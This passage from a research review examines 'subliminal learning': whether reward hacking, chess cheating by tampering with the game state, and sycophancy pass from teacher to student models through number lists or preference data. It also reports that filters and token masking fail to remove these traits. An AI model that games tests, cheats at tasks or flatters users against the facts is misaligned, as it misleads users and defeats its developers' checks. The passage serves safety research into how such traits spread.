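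Azarbal replied that the study had already sampled ten responses per problem, which makes this explanation less likely. A problem drops out only if all ten responses are hacks. The chance of that is about 0.1% if the model hacks the problem half the time, and about 35% if it hacks it 90% of the time. With an average hack rate of 28%, the filter probably removed few problems, unless the model hacked some of them almost every time.

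The same commenter gave an 80% chance that removing rollouts with a stated intention to pass tests would halve the effect in the other models, but only a 60% chance that it would reduce the hidden part by a similar amount. Azarbal expected that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the others. Both forecasters assumed that GPT-4o-mini learned partly from something other models can't learn from, but their forecasts aren't evidence that it did.

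The labels could also be wrong, since a judge model can miss hacks. In an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini reasoned about each problem and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. The researchers could check those choices without a judge, and they saw the same effect.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, shows that models can also learn less misbehavior when the prompts used for generating data and for training differ in a suitable way. This held in tasks that rewarded gaming a metric, passing tests or deceiving. Encouraging misbehavior during data generation and removing the encouragement for training strongly induced it. These findings make the original result more credible, but they don't show whether visible reasoning or hidden statistics carried the misbehavior, because a prompt can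 change both in everything a model writes.

### A chess cheat that wrote only numbers

Dubiński and colleagues completely removed visible content as a route for copying the misbehavior. Their teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, steered to cheat at chess against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game, such as by changing the stored position of the pieces. They searched for a steering vector by trying random changes and favoring those that led to more wins or more serious cheating. The steered teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

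The teacher then continued lists of random numbers with its reasoning switched off. A format filter kept only answers made up of numbers and separators. Three students, all starting from the unsteered Qwen model, trained on the first 100,000 of these answers for ten passes. Each student then played 64 games of chess with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Games with a hacking attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 10.9% |
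| Students of the cheating teacher | 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% |
| Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers | at most 7.3% |

The students of the cheating teacher won 43.2% of their games, and every win required a hack. With 64 games, a rate of 62.5% has a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between the students may therefore be chance, but the difference from the controls clearly isn't. The random vectors were as strong as the cheating vector, which rules out general disruption of the teacher as the cause. Training on numbers didn't by itself increase cheating.

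This is the best evidence that a tendency to reward-hack can pass through a hidden signal, but it comes from only one steered teacher. A teacher that learned to hack during reinforcement learning would have changes spread across its weights, and these might not pass on as easily as one fixed vector. Dubiński and colleagues also didn't train a student from another model family on the chess teacher's numbers. In their letter-counting experiment, such a student learned nothing.

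### Probabilities reveal more than text

The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as the numbers it wrote. The loss covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists, none of which has an obvious connection to chess or cheating.

Text contains one draw from the teacher's distribution at each position, while the teacher's probabilities include much of the distribution. Suppose cheating makes a teacher write "7" in some position 10.5% of the time instead of 10%. After 10,000 draws, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.3 points, so a student could barely detect the 0.5-point difference from text. With the teacher's probabilities, the difference is visible in a single example. In real data the preceding numbers also vary, which makes a small shift even harder to learn from samples.

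In the same study, students that could see the teacher's probabilities learned to answer in French after a woman's name from only 90,000 number lists. A student trained on text alone needed about 3.4 million lists before it first answered in French. Its rate of French answers on prompts with names from the teacher's training reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end. The two experiments used different kinds of teacher, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much seeing the probabilities helps.

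Sampled text alone can transmit some traits. A student picked up skill at letter counting from the text of its teacher's everyday answers, and its accuracy reached 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models. But they report no text-only version of the chess experiment, so the chess result applies most directly to developers who distill from their own models or from open ones, where they can use the probabilities. Someone who trains on text from another company's model may get a much weaker signal.

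### Sycophancy through number lists

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) ran a similar test of sycophancy on a much smaller model, GPT-2. They fine-tuned one copy to agree with users' incorrect statements and another to correct them. The sycophantic copy, which agreed with incorrect statements more than 90% of the time, was the teacher. The researchers asked it for 10,000 sequences of random numbers, then trained copies of the corrective model on between 100 and 8,000 of those sequences. Control students trained on numbers from the original GPT-2.

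After only 250 examples, the student's sycophancy rate reached about 94%, a change of more than 50%. It stayed within roughly 10% of that level as the researchers added more data. They described this as a sharp threshold beyond which alignment fails.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution about attributing it to a hidden signal. Vir and Bhatnagar's student matched its teacher after 250 examples, while Feng and colleagues found that 25,800 were too few to transfer an animal preference when they trained all of a model's weights. Vir and Bhatnagar mention no low-rank adapter, and their measurements of weight changes suggest that they trained the whole model too. A hidden signal could be stronger in GPT-2, but there are simpler explanations.

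One possibility is that the data contained more than numbers. The only filter that Vir and Bhatnagar describe removed sequences containing any of six numbers, such as 666 and 911. GPT-2 was not built to follow instructions, so a copy trained to agree with people might answer a request for numbers partly in agreeable prose. Most later number experiments checked that the outputs contained only numbers, which would have settled this.

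The measurement is also weak because it relied on a small sentence-embedding model to judge whether each answer was sycophantic. Such models place sentences with similar wording close together, so they may fail to separate "you are right" from "you are not right." An answer full of stray numbers would also get a score, even though it would be neither sycophantic nor honest.

A further problem is that the student began as a corrective model, so fine-tuning on almost anything might have eroded its tendency to correct users. Comparison with the control students can show whether this happened, but Vir and Bhatnagar defined their threshold relative to untrained GPT-2. Every student, including the controls, lost about 25% on a reasoning benchmark, so general damage did occur.

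Their own figures seem to contradict their further conclusion that the sycophantic numbers moved the weights in nearly the same direction as the control numbers. Both students moved 40 to 45 units from the starting model and ended up about 35 units apart, which gives a cosine similarity between 0.62 and 0.70. The two changes had a lot in common, but the difference between them was nearly as large as either one.

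Vir and Bhatnagar used a control teacher but no student from another model family, and they report no repeated runs. Their experiment is weak evidence on its own that sycophancy passes through numbers, but it justifies repeating the test with a modern model and a better judge.

### Masking the words for yes and no

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the teacher, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, learned to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. A student then learned from the teacher's probabilities in conversations about new claims. The loss excluded the tokens that most obviously show whether the model agrees, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong".

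Sycophancy is measured as the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase in agreement with true ones, so that a model isn't counted as sycophantic just for saying yes more often to everything. By this measure, the student picked up 63% of the teacher's effect, averaged over three runs. It was also more likely to affirm the specific falsehood in a user's claim, which a general tendency to say yes would not explain.

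Masking the words most closely related to the markers reduced the figure only to 59%. Masking up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted the teacher's stance, along with their neighbors, didn't remove the behavior either. A judge from a third model family found almost none of the behavior in open-ended answers from a student of a neutral teacher. The main results also held for a Qwen teacher and student.

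This is good evidence that a filter for agreeable words would not stop a student from becoming sycophantic. It doesn't show that the signal was hidden, because the prompts still contained the users' claims. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a teacher that continues with "Sydney" agrees without using a typical word of agreement. The names and facts differ between claims, so a list of a thousand tokens could easily miss some of them.

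Each sycophantic student came from the same model family as its teacher. Testing a student from an unrelated family would help distinguish the two explanations, and replacing the claims with unrelated prompts would be an even more direct test. The paper describes its result as transfer with the triggering condition present, and leaves open whether unrelated data would also transfer the sycophancy.

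### Sycophancy from preference data

Developers often train models on preferences as well as on examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each data point has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the student learns from the difference between them.

One way to pass on sycophancy through such data is to select existing pairs, so no sycophantic teacher has to write anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* does this with a prompt demanding extreme flattery, using the same method as for the prompt about an evil AI. The small OLMo model scored 740,000 pairs by how much the prompt increased its preference for the chosen response, and students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs.

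Sycophancy rose in the OLMo model that had scored the pairs and in four other models, including ones from the Llama and Qwen families, so the effect is probably not an accident of one model's weights. All five were more sycophantic than both the untrained models and students trained on randomly selected pairs. SALVE, the search method that recovers a prompt from data, also produced readable descriptions of the trait, such as "I will only compliment you".

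The evidence therefore favors a cue with a shared meaning, spread over many pairs that look ordinary individually. Nobody has yet removed that cue and trained again. Failures with this method would also need careful interpretation, since Feng and colleagues found that a preference didn't transfer this way when DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found the same trait in a real training pipeline, where no one had tried to instill it. The study examined OLMo 3, whose developers released its data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The seven-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before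 DPO and 32% afterwards.

In about half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to pushback. A student trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6%. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference came from which model's responses the student learned to prefer.

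Blank and colleagues then had nine models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families write new responses to the same prompts, and trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation among the students. The effect of the Qwen pair also appeared in a student built on Llama, whose sycophancy more than doubled.

They searched the data in several ways for visible examples that could teach sycophancy. Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the full dataset, had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in. A judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A student that copied this visible pattern should have become less sycophantic.

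The researchers also tried filtering. They removed the 60,000 examples that most closely matched the change in the model's internal activity, but this didn't reduce sycophancy. The signal may be spread across too many examples for filtering to work. About 75,000 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset at random without weakening it.

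Differences in ability between the teachers complicate the interpretation. The two teachers in each pair came from the same family, so they differed in size as well as in sycophancy, and larger models are often more sycophantic. The student may have learned to write like a large model and become more sycophantic as a side effect. Comparing teachers of similar size and quality but different sycophancy would separate the effect of the teacher's sycophancy from that of its ability.

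A signal tied to one set of weights is still unlikely, because the effect transferred from Qwen to OLMo and Llama. A shared but subtle cue, such as how readily a response adapts to the user's request, fits the evidence better, though Blank and colleagues did not identify one. Ordinary distillation may be safer here than DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

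### Studies against controls

The table compares these experiments with the deletion study by Dang and colleagues, which has the most closely matched control teachers. One column covers both control teachers and regenerated data, because a control teacher's answers to the same prompts also serve as regenerated data. The table omits matched in-context exposure because none of these studies reports it for its own training data. The largest gap is for reward hacking, where no experiment has yet taken realistic rollouts, removed the reasoning about tests, and trained both a related and an unrelated student on the rest.

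| Experiment | Control teacher or regenerated responses | Student from another family | Content removed | Search for readable cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with hacks filtered out | No unprompted teacher | Only other OpenAI models | Hacks in programs, but not in reasoning | 32% of rollouts state an intention to pass tests |
| Cheating at chess | Unsteered and randomly steered teachers | None | Everything except number tokens | None reported |
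| Sycophantic GPT-2 | Original GPT-2 | None | Sequences with any of six numbers | None reported |
| Sycophancy with masked words | Neutral teacher | None | Up to 1,000 telling tokens and their neighbors | Masking the telling tokens did not remove the trait |
| Preference pairs selected for flattery | Random pairs from the same dataset | Yes, and the trait appeared | None | Recovered prompts describe flattery |
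| OLMo 3 preference training | Other pairs of teachers, and swapped labels | Yes, and the trait appeared | Up to 60,000 suspect examples | Agreement no more common in chosen responses |
| Agents that delete | Random and format-matched teachers | Yes, but inconclusive | Plans with deletion keywords | Simple measures found no carrier |
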